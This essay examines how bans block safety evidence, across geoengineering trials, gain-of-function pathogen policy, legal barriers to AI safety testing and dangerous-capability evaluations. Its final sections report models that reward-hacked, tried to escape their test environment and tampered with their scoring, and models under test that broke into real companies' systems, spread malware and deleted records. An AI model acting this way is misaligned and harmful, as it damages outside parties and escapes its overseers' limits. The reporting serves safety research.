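Several researchers have proposed safeguards to stop experiments from building momentum towards deployment. Gregory Nemet, in a paper summarised by Solar Geoengineering Updates, finds a very large gap in scale between current experiments and deployment. He suggests that tests of intermediate size could reduce the uncertainty, but that they would need "exit ramps" to prevent automatic escalation. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) lists 45 research activities, chosen by working backwards from the decision on whether anyone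 could ever use the technology responsibly. O'Loughlin and Visioni (2026), in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, would judge each experiment on its rigour, safety, usefulness, public engagement and transparency.

Of these, exit ramps address the objection most directly, provided researchers define them before the first test. For example, researchers could state how much ozone loss would end work on a material. ARIA's conditions require a team to halt an experiment if monitoring reveals unexpected effects, but do not specify which findings would end a whole line of research.

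### Permits instead of bans

Hester, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Segall propose that American states replace blanket bans with permits. They argue that a state with a total ban loses the power to set conditions, require monitoring or make researchers publish their results. Bans can also prohibit activities that legislators never meant to stop. Five states that have proposed or enacted bans have cloud-seeding programmes, which release particles into clouds to produce more rain or snow.

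The model bill in SRM360's *Beyond the Ban* would regulate only the release of material into the air, not computer models or laboratory work. Anyone planning a release above a certain size would need a permit, and the state would set that threshold based on "substantial environmental impacts". The bill would also prohibit commercial geoengineering without a permit and require a public register of applications and decisions.

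This would be a clear improvement on a law that applies the same rules to a kilogram of chalk dust as to a fleet of aircraft. But it would have done little to help SCoPEx or the Alameda project. Both were probably far too small to reach a threshold based on environmental impact, so neither would have needed a permit or appeared in the public register. They failed because people nearby felt that nobody had consulted them. States could fix this cheaply by requiring public notice and a local meeting for every outdoor release, however small, and reserving the full permit process for larger ones.

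## Pathogen research where the experiment itself is the danger

The argument that a ban blocks the evidence needed to lift it is weakest for gain-of-function research on dangerous pathogens. Releasing less dust makes a geoengineering test safer, but using less of a virus does little to limit the harm if it escapes, because one infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic. Biologists use "gain of function" for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most of this work is harmless. The dispute is about the few experiments that may make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease.

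### The bird flu studies and the halt of 2012

In late 2011 a US biosecurity advisory board reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams had produced strains that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. The board first advised the journals to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it supported publishing revised versions of the papers in full, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

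The dispute led to the first halt, as Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the lead researchers on both papers, agreed to stop this type of work for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year. One reason they gave for resuming was that the NIH had presented a draft framework for deciding which H5N1 studies to fund. They had been waiting for rules, which officials could write without results from the suspended experiments.

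The final framework, issued in February 2013, required a study to meet seven criteria. One was that no feasible, less risky method could answer the same scientific question. Another, which Epstein considers the most important, was that the virus could evolve naturally. If a virus would never arise in nature, the only likely source of an outbreak is the laboratory that made it.

### The funding pause of 2014

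In 2014, leading federal laboratories reported that staff had shipped live anthrax they thought was dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved enhanced pathogens, but they happened at institutions that should have had the best safety procedures in the country.

One group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks, the benefits and the safer alternatives. Another group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could do the work safely, and that the benefits of research are too unpredictable for such an assessment to be accurate.

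In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for studies likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked scientists already doing such studies to stop voluntarily, according to MPR News' *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014). The pause would last until the government had consulted widely and adopted a new policy.

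Agency heads could exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". When the pause ended, Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said that it had halted 21 projects and that the agency had exempted 10 of them. The original wording had evidently covered much work that officials did not want to stop.

Lifting the pause required a policy, not proof of safety, so this was not a deadlock in the strict sense. The assessment the Cambridge Working Group wanted could also draw on accident records and epidemic models, so it didn't require anyone to create a dangerous virus.

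### What safer experiments could replace

Defenders of the research argue that surveillance alone cannot show which animal viruses threaten people. Many strains circulate in birds, and researchers cannot tell from a gene sequence how close a strain is to spreading between humans. The most direct way to find out is to change the virus and test how it spreads. In a 2014 statement reproduced in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*, the NIH said it had funded such studies partly because they help assess the pandemic potential of emerging pathogens.

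The epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, doubt that anyone could use knowledge of dangerous mutations in time. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of severe bird flu, but a major public database received only about 1,400 H5N1 sequences, most of them over eight months old when they appeared. The same mutation can also have different effects in different strains, so a list of dangerous mutations would give unreliable warnings. And governments do not always act on stronger signs. Most live bird markets in China stayed open even though another bird flu, H7N9, was already infecting people there. Faster sequencing would weaken only the first of these three objections.

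Lipsitch and Galvani propose safer ways to study how flu adapts to people:

- computer models of viral proteins, and comparisons of gene sequences that scientists already have;
- laboratory tests on single proteins, or on viruses that cannot reproduce;
- comparisons of natural samples from birds and people;
- animal experiments with seasonal flu viruses, to which people already have some immunity.

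They would also fund vaccines that work against many strains, which would make predicting the next strain less important. They accept that a full understanding of transmission will eventually require experiments on whole viruses. Experiments on seasonal strains can supply some of that knowledge, but they cannot show whether a particular bird virus could become able to spread between people.

How much this gap matters depends on what the substitute is supposed to achieve. The 2013 framework asked whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question, while Lipsitch and Galvani ask whether it could bring the same benefit to public health. In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, Evans (2018) similarly criticises the government's later framework for overlooking how different experiments can promote the same values. This criticism is convincing because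 an applicant can rule out every substitute by asking only what would make one bird virus spread through the air, even though there are many other ways to study how to protect people from the next flu pandemic.

### Working out the expected harm

According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, Lipsitch and his co-authors consider these experiments unjustified unless an objective, quantitative analysis proves that their additional benefits over safer methods outweigh their additional risks.

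Lipsitch and Galvani start from an estimate of two laboratory-acquired infections per 1,000 laboratory-years in American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. They consider a programme of ten laboratories working for ten years, or 100 laboratory-years. The chance of at least one infection is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%.

Most infections would probably not start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Galvani cite an estimate that a worker infected with flu has at least a 10% chance of starting extensive spread, and simple models that give between 5% and 60%. If r is that chance, the risk that the whole programme causes an outbreak is

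1 − (1 − 0.002r)^100

The last column of the table assumes, purely for illustration, that the outbreak becomes a pandemic that kills one million people.

| Chance that an infection spreads widely (r) | Chance that the programme causes an outbreak | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10% | 2% | 20,000 |
| 60% | 11% | 110,000 |

The middle row implies about 200 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Later in 2014, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million, a much higher range because they assumed a far deadlier pandemic.

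Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, rejected these figures. He argued that an average across many laboratories and microbes was a poor guide to his own laboratory, which had extra containment and vaccinated staff. He multiplied the effects of his safeguards and calculated an expected wait of billions of years for an accidental pandemic.

The average depends on a small number of reported infections, and a well-run laboratory may be much safer than average. But Fouchier's multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently, when poor management or a faulty procedure could weaken several at once. By the 3/n rule, no realistic number of years without a pandemic could confirm a risk as low as his estimate.

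The benefits are just as uncertain, but we can calculate how large they would have to be. Suppose a natural pandemic has a one-in-three chance of occurring in the same decade and would also kill a million people, for an expected toll of about 330,000. In the middle row, the programme would have to prevent about 6% of those deaths, beyond what safer research could prevent, to balance its own risk. With Fouchier's figures, almost any benefit would be enough.

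### What three years of deliberation produced

During the pause, the government commissioned two symposia from the National Academies, a risk–benefit analysis from the contractor Gryphon Scientific, and recommendations from its biosecurity advisory board. Gryphon's analysis, delivered in April 2016, compared accidents involving enhanced strains with the same accidents involving natural ones. It concentrated on relative risk because data on laboratory accidents and human error were too poor to estimate absolute probabilities reliably. The analysis could therefore help officials rank experiments, but it could not settle the dispute between Lipsitch and Fouchier.

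A month later, the advisory board recommended extra review only for experiments likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Epstein considers this definition a significant advance because earlier rules had listed particular viruses. Some researchers objected that nobody can know what an experiment will produce before doing it. Epstein answers that it makes no sense to complete a project to find out whether anyone should have started it.

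The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department, which includes the NIH, adopted its own framework that December, ending the department's pause after more than three years. The new criteria closely resembled those of 2013, with explicit requirements that the benefits justify the risks and that the research be ethically justifiable. The pause had produced a better definition and a fuller analysis, but very little new data. Nobody ran experiments like the polyoma experiments of the 1970s, which had tested the feared accident with a safe stand-in. The government could have addressed the largest gap in Gryphon's analysis by paying high-containment laboratories to measure their staff's error rates with harmless microbes.

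### Four reviews in seven years

Officials reviewed only four projects under the 2017 framework. They approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Epstein contrasts this with a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals reported that their institutions did research that might create enhanced pathogens of this kind. Either many of those 63 misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant research was not being reviewed.

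The question became much more contentious after the Covid-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, where a research institute had engineered bat coronaviruses with NIH funding. There is still no definitive evidence about whether the pandemic virus came from a laboratory or from animals. The NIH says the viruses in the project it funded were too genetically different from the pandemic virus to have produced it. Critics argued that the agency should have applied the pause, and later the framework, to that grant.

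The NIH had instead required the researchers to stop and report if an engineered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In a crop trial, a stopping rule like this can end the experiment before much harm occurs. With a virus, it takes effect only after the more vigorous virus exists, so staged testing offers less protection.

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that sent more studies for special review, though it was narrower than a 2023 proposal (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus for clarity but was disappointed that the public would see few details of the reviews (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Epstein criticizes the policy for dropping the requirement that the pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic, which had kept researchers from creating threats that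 would otherwise never exist.

### The 2025 order and tuberculosis research

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that required a replacement for the 2024 policy and, in the meantime, suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, but other experts feared that its vague wording would stop useful, low-risk studies.

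The NIH soon suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them and reported that the agency had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. The order covered work that might make a microbe resistant to treatment. Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find out how the bacterium develops drug resistance, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and some were meant to weaken it.

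NIH specialists had tried to narrow the list. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency said staff had "inappropriately" decided which projects were dangerous and removed the others. Its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group reports that this added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the reviewers had judged safe.

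The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the NIH had halted experiments that had been standard and safe for more than 40 years. Some review was reasonable, because a laboratory strain with new drug resistance could be dangerous if it escaped. But tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and delaying research on treatments also causes harm. The NIH made this harm larger than necessary by refusing to let its specialists separate routine studies from dangerous ones.

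The suspension was supposed to be short, but by September 2025 the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy. Reason (2025) reported that critics of gain-of-function research were also disappointed, because they saw signs that the NIH was still funding risky virus research. The broad wording had therefore stopped work that few people had complained about without satisfying those who wanted a ban.

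### The prohibition of 2026

The replacement policy arrived in July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, extending the range of species it infects or recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund research that could cause serious harm to society if it seeks one of these outcomes or has a substantial risk of achieving it. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of such work.

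If research only might lead to one of the seven outcomes, an independent body must review it first. Scientists must change the experiments to avoid the prohibited results, and stop at once if the work may have produced one anyway. Purely computational research remains legal unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list. The ban doesn't cover privately funded research, but institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report it.

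The policy does not specify what evidence would lift the prohibition, though the White House science office must review the policy at least every four years. The prohibition reflects a judgement that the benefits of such research do not outweigh its risks "in any circumstance". Yet a footnote directs officials to weigh the possible medical benefits against the possible harm, so whether a study counts as prohibited might depend on how they judge its benefits.

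In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch said officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins who had applauded parts of the 2024 policy, said in the same article that she thought the new one was meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

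The suspended projects were to stay paused after the policy came out, until agencies had issued guidance and set up the review body, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy gives two deadlines for the guidance, mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. A tuberculosis researcher whose grant stopped in July 2025 was therefore waiting for administrative steps, and better safety data would not have shortened the wait.

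A separate proposal could provide some of the accident data that Gryphon lacked. In August 2026 the NIH published a draft biosafety policy to replace its guidelines from the 1970s, with comments open until 19 October (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The existing guidelines cover only genetically engineered material, but the draft also covers natural microbes that cause human disease. Institutions would have to report every confirmed or potential laboratory infection, and every incident at the two highest containment levels (NIH, 2026). To calculate accident rates from those reports, the agency would also need to record how many laboratories handle each pathogen and for how long. Nobody would have to enhance a virus to collect this information, because it would all come from work that is already permitted.

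## AI safety tests that the law forbids

The direct way to test whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children is to ask it for one. Companies have no equally good substitute for this test, whereas biosafety researchers can study laboratory accidents without enhancing a virus. In Britain, making or possessing a sexual image of a child is a crime even if a computer generated it, and the law made no exception for companies testing their own safeguards. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds these images online and has them removed, warned that testers could commit an offence by accidentally producing one (IWF (2025)).

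The ban on the images blocked evidence about whether image generators' safeguards worked, and companies released their models without that evidence. This is not quite a strict deadlock, because hardly anyone wants to lift the ban and no law kept the models off the market until somebody proved them safe.

Child-protection groups still expected developers to prevent abuse. In 2024 several large companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed up to principles from Thorn, a US non-profit that builds child-safety technology. The companies promised to stress-test their models for the ability to generate child sexual abuse material, but only as far as the law allowed.

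### Inferring safety from indirect signs

Developers can search a model's training data for abuse images. Software compares each picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so nobody has to look at them. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University used this method on LAION-5B, a public index of billions of online images that developers had used to train image generators. He found more than 3,000 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. But a model trained on data without abuse images may still be able to produce them by combining things it learned separately.

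Developers can also send a model written requests and check that a filter blocks them before any image appears. This tests the filter, but not what the model would produce if a request got past it.

Testers can come closer with a surrogate experiment that checks separately whether a model produces adult pornography and whether it produces ordinary pictures of children. A model that cannot do one of these is less likely to combine them. If it can do both, the testers know that the danger is plausible, but not whether the safeguards would stop it.

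Testers have a better substitute for fake intimate images of adults. The British offence covers images made without the person's consent, so a tester can use a consenting volunteer, though not a child, who cannot give that consent.

The UK Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* said that developers could not tell when their safeguards failed. That slightly overstates the problem, since a filter that lets an obvious request through has failed. Indirect tests can reveal such failures, but they are much worse at showing that safeguards work.

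### Britain's testing defence

On 12 November 2025 the government proposed amending the Crime and Policing Bill to give authorised testers a legal defence. The bill already included a power to authorise tests for child abuse images. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the new version also covered other child-abuse content (such as advice on grooming), extreme pornography, and intimate images made without consent.

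Parliament passed the bill in spring 2026. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create the defence by regulations, on these terms:

- The defence protects only people whom the Secretary of State has authorised.
- They may test whether a technology can produce prohibited material, or investigate whether someone built or adapted it for that purpose.
- Ministers may attach conditions, change them, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation.
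- Breaking a condition may be a crime, punishable by a fine.
- Testers may have to pay fees that cover the government's costs.
- The defence applies only to listed offences, such as making indecent images of children or possessing an AI model designed to produce them.

The UK Government's announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) gave AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of possible testers. Ministers may also authorise government staff. Parliament must approve the regulations, but not each authorisation. The Home Office argued that the technical conditions would need to change quickly as AI develops.

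The government promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to design the safeguards for protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks of illegal images and supporting the researchers, who may find the work distressing. Its AI Security Institute has also developed a safety protocol with Thorn.

### What the abuse figures show

To support the amendment, ministers cited Internet Watch Foundation figures that compared January to October 2025 with the same months of 2024.

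| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of AI-generated abuse material | 199 | 426 |
| AI images and videos found | 6,459 | 5,560 |
| Images and videos in the most severe legal category | 2,621 | 3,086 |
| Images of children aged two or under | 5 | 92 |

The headline figure, the number of reports, had more than doubled, but the total number of images and videos fell. Both are possible because a report is a web page, which may contain one image or many. The material was also becoming more severe, and the number of videos was growing very fast. A later factsheet, the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), gives 3,443 AI-generated videos for the whole of 2025, and its percentage increase implies that there were only 13 the year before.

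These figures are good evidence of a growing problem, but they don't show how much of it testing could prevent. Offenders often take an ordinary model and retrain it on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Tests can help a developer improve the safeguards on its own service, but the developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. Authorised testers could examine the adapted models that offenders share, which might help developers make future models harder to misuse.

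### In force, but not yet usable

Under *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 255*, the two sections on testing came into force on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act passed. But they only give ministers the power to create the defence. Ministers do not appear to have made the necessary regulations by early December 2026, so a developer who ran the direct test would still risk prosecution more than a year after the announcement. Meanwhile, the Internet Watch Foundation found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF (2026)).

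In the Lords, the minister promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards" (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Designing these takes time, but ministers could authorise a few experienced testers first and extend the scheme later.

The testing sections also do not require anyone to test. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted a duty on developers. Baroness Kidron and three other peers proposed a duty in an amendment recorded in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*. It would have required online services, including AI chatbots, to assess the risk of people using them to make abuse images. Services under the Online Safety Act would have had to report any risk to the regulator, Ofcom, within two working days. When a member of Parliament asked about compulsory testing,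 Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the government that "no option is off the table", but made no commitment.

The campaigners have a point, because a voluntary scheme will attract careful companies more than careless ones. A company that expects bad results has little reason to apply. But requiring direct tests would make sense only once the defence exists, because until then companies would have to risk breaking the law to comply.

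### Leaks, misuse and harm in the test itself

An authorised tester could leak illegal images or methods for producing them. Leaked methods may be more dangerous, because anyone who learns how to get past a safeguard can do it repeatedly. Testers could reduce both risks by working on isolated computers, deleting each image after recording the result, and telling only the developer how they got past the safeguards.

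Someone who wants the images for other reasons could also use a licence as cover. This risk is a strong argument against a general research exemption, because any defendant could claim to have been testing. Under the British scheme, ministers approve testers beforehand, and the defence covers only work connected with a test. The ban still applies to everyone else. Britain already licenses laboratories to hold illegal drugs for research on much the same basis.

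The hardest objection is that making such an image is wrong in itself, even if nobody outside the laboratory sees it. The image may resemble a real child, perhaps one who has already been abused. The government's factsheet mentions a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Testers can avoid using real children's names or photographs, but they cannot be sure that a generated face does not resemble a real child.

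Supporters can reply that if a safeguard works, testing it produces no illegal images. If it fails, a single image may be enough to show that it needs fixing, so testers can stop there. This does little harm compared with leaving the fault for offenders to find. People who regard producing such an image as absolutely wrong will not accept that comparison, but they would then have to rely on the indirect signs.

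Even a model that passes such a test may still produce illegal images. If 3,000 independent attempts produced none, the true success rate could still be 1 in 1,000 by the 3/n rule. At that rate, a million similar attempts by offenders would produce about 1,000 images. Offenders may also try methods testers never thought of, so developers would need to repeat the tests as new methods appear.

Ministers also decide who may look for faults. If they authorise only developers, the public will have to trust companies to judge their own products. Britain avoided this problem in its GM crop trials. The Act does not require ministers to publish the testers' names or results. Ministers could still make each authorisation conditional on publishing a summary that does not reveal how to defeat a safeguard.

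### What American testers can do

US federal law bans computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from sexual images of a real child. In 2025, the law had no exception for safety tests. People who possessed fewer than three images had a defence if they promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. That might protect someone who produced an image by accident, but not a company that planned thousands of attempts to get a model to produce them.

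The US Constitution protects some material that British law bans. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on virtual images made without real children. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images because the defendant had kept them privately at home. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, discusses how far the two countries' laws differ. A right to private possession at home is little help to a company testing a commercial model, and the limits of the constitutional protection are too uncertain for its lawyers to rely on.

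A bill in Congress, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would encourage developers to screen their training data for known abuse images and would limit their liability if they followed federal guidance. This would reduce the legal risk of one of the indirect checks but would not authorise the direct test. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford legal researcher, has called for Congress to protect good-faith testers. Britain's scheme is further along, but neither Britain nor the United States yet offers testers a usable defence.

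### Copyright locks and terms of service

Outside researchers who look for racial bias or dangerous advice in AI systems face milder obstacles. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. An exemption for security research already existed, and researchers asked for another to cover tests of bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI.

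The Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024. It accepted that the research was valuable, but found too little evidence that Section 1201 prevented it. Much of the work, such as writing prompts that get around a model's safeguards, might not break that law at all. The researchers' larger problem was that companies could close their accounts for breaking the terms of service, and a copyright exemption would not stop that. This was a fair reading of the Office's limited powers, but it left researchers without a legal team unsure whether their work was legal under Section 1201.

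Safety testers risk losing their accounts. Midjourney, an image-generation company, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its system could reproduce scenes from films. Terms of service often forbid trying to get around safeguards, which safety testers have to do.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and more than 20 colleagues, including Southen, proposed a "safe harbour" in which companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts. It would cover researchers who tested in good faith and followed rules on privacy and disclosure. To keep companies from admitting only friendly researchers, an independent body such as a university could approve applicants, and anyone who lost an account could appeal.

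Several companies, including Google, Anthropic and Meta, had already promised not to sue people who reported ordinary security flaws. OpenAI extended its promise to some academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. In early 2026 HackerOne, which runs schemes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. Companies have been slower to promise that researchers will keep their accounts, although researchers need this protection most often.

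Companies could adopt both promises without waiting for a legislature. But a company can waive only its own right to sue or close an account, so it cannot give anyone permission to make illegal images.

### Nuclear secrets and government testers

A similar problem arises when a company wants to know whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out independently. Company staff without security clearance therefore cannot lawfully collect correct answers to compare with the model's, and they may not recognise a dangerous answer when the model gives one.

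Anthropic addressed this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. From 2024 the agency's specialists tested Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting, then gave the company a list of warning signs it could use outside that setting. Anthropic built software to distinguish dangerous conversations from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power or medicine. In a preliminary test on artificial conversations, the software caught about 95% of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms. In real use it also flagged some harmless conversations about events in the news.

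The agency already had the expertise and the authority to handle the secrets, so nobody had to relax the secrecy law. British ministers could start similarly by authorising government staff or the Internet Watch Foundation, whose analysts already work with illegal images. The nuclear arrangement is harder for outsiders to check because they cannot see the questions or answers. A second team with clearance, independent of the company and the original testers, could repeat some of the tests and publish whether it reached the same conclusion.

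## Testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping to make a weapon or breaking into computers. Most are legal, though criminal law forbids a few. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. They learn most from tests that resemble real use, but a realistic test of a dangerous ability can cause harm. In 2026, models that companies were testing broke into outside organisations' computers, and the companies responded by making some of their tests less realistic.

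### What the tests involve

The simplest test is a set of exam questions, for example on why a biology experiment might have failed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight question sets to study how much AI helps novices. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts using only the internet were available for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four. AI models working alone often scored higher than novices with AI, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

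Simulated tasks test what a model does, as well as what it knows. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking ability, the model must break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of information. Other simulations give a model an ordinary office job and check whether it alters records or hides a code change. Anthropic argues that concrete cases like these let developers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

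Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model on 80 real training tasks in which it could earn its reward by cheating. The model then tried to break out of its simulated test environment, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Another AI model faked the response to every action, so nothing reached a real computer. The original model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, behaved much better in the same simulations.

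That comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause the wider misbehaviour. Nobody could have established this by watching a finished model. The finding also matters for ordinary training, because earlier in the year Anthropic had found faults, including opportunities to cheat, in more than 10% of its regular training tasks.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open | What more realism would risk |
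|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Whether a model has the relevant knowledge | Whether anyone could put the knowledge to use | Leaks of dangerous questions and answers |
| Simulated tasks | Whether a model can complete a long task, and which rules it breaks | Whether it would behave the same way with real systems | Damage to real systems |
| Trials with novices | Whether AI help changes what people can do | What skilled people could do, or what newer models would add | Teaching dangerous skills |
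| Deliberately faulty models | What causes a fault, and whether monitors catch it | How common the fault is in ordinary models | Theft or accidental use of a harmful model |

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Answering questions about biology is much easier than doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of whether AI helps beginners do such work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

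For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and let them try each task as often as they liked. The five tasks, which included measuring small volumes of liquid and growing human cells, tested skills that more dangerous work would require. None involved a dangerous pathogen. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

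Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the study's main measure, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that could be due to chance. But the AI group got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

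After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped modestly or not at all, but it probably did not triple the chance of success.

The comparison on the core tasks is weak evidence because few people in either group completed them. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group.

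The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a single process. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, so users with more practice might have benefited more. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since models and users are both improving. They published in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended, and companies had released newer models by then. Laboratory trials will probably always lag behind the newest models. Question sets are faster and can often rule out a danger, since a model that fails them is unlikely to help much in the laboratory. When a model passes, only a laboratory trial can show whether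 its knowledge is useful in practice.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks". Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The models also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

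The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and it later found a fourth. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises. The Claude models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment. The company was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which put malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model then gained access to a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. A third model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns started from earlier points in the record.

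Other testers reported similar incidents. In August Britain's AI Security Institute said that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Meta also revealed that a model had reached real organisations during an evaluation (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). These incidents strengthened calls to slow or halt AI development.

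Rare behaviour is easy to miss in a sample of test records, which is all Anthropic had generally checked. Its first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, and a check of a random tenth of those runs would have had a 53% chance of missing all six. Anthropic has since searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as severe.

### Pauses and offline tests

Anthropic paused its own hacking tests of unreleased models and those run by outside evaluators, then restarted them under new rules. By default, the tests run without internet access, and evaluators must verify the isolation each time. They must also tell the model exactly what it may do, check that the exercise has a permitted solution, and use a live monitor that ends a run if the model goes beyond its task. Some tests can still use the internet if Anthropic and the evaluator show that they would reliably detect and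 stop any run in which the model goes beyond its task.

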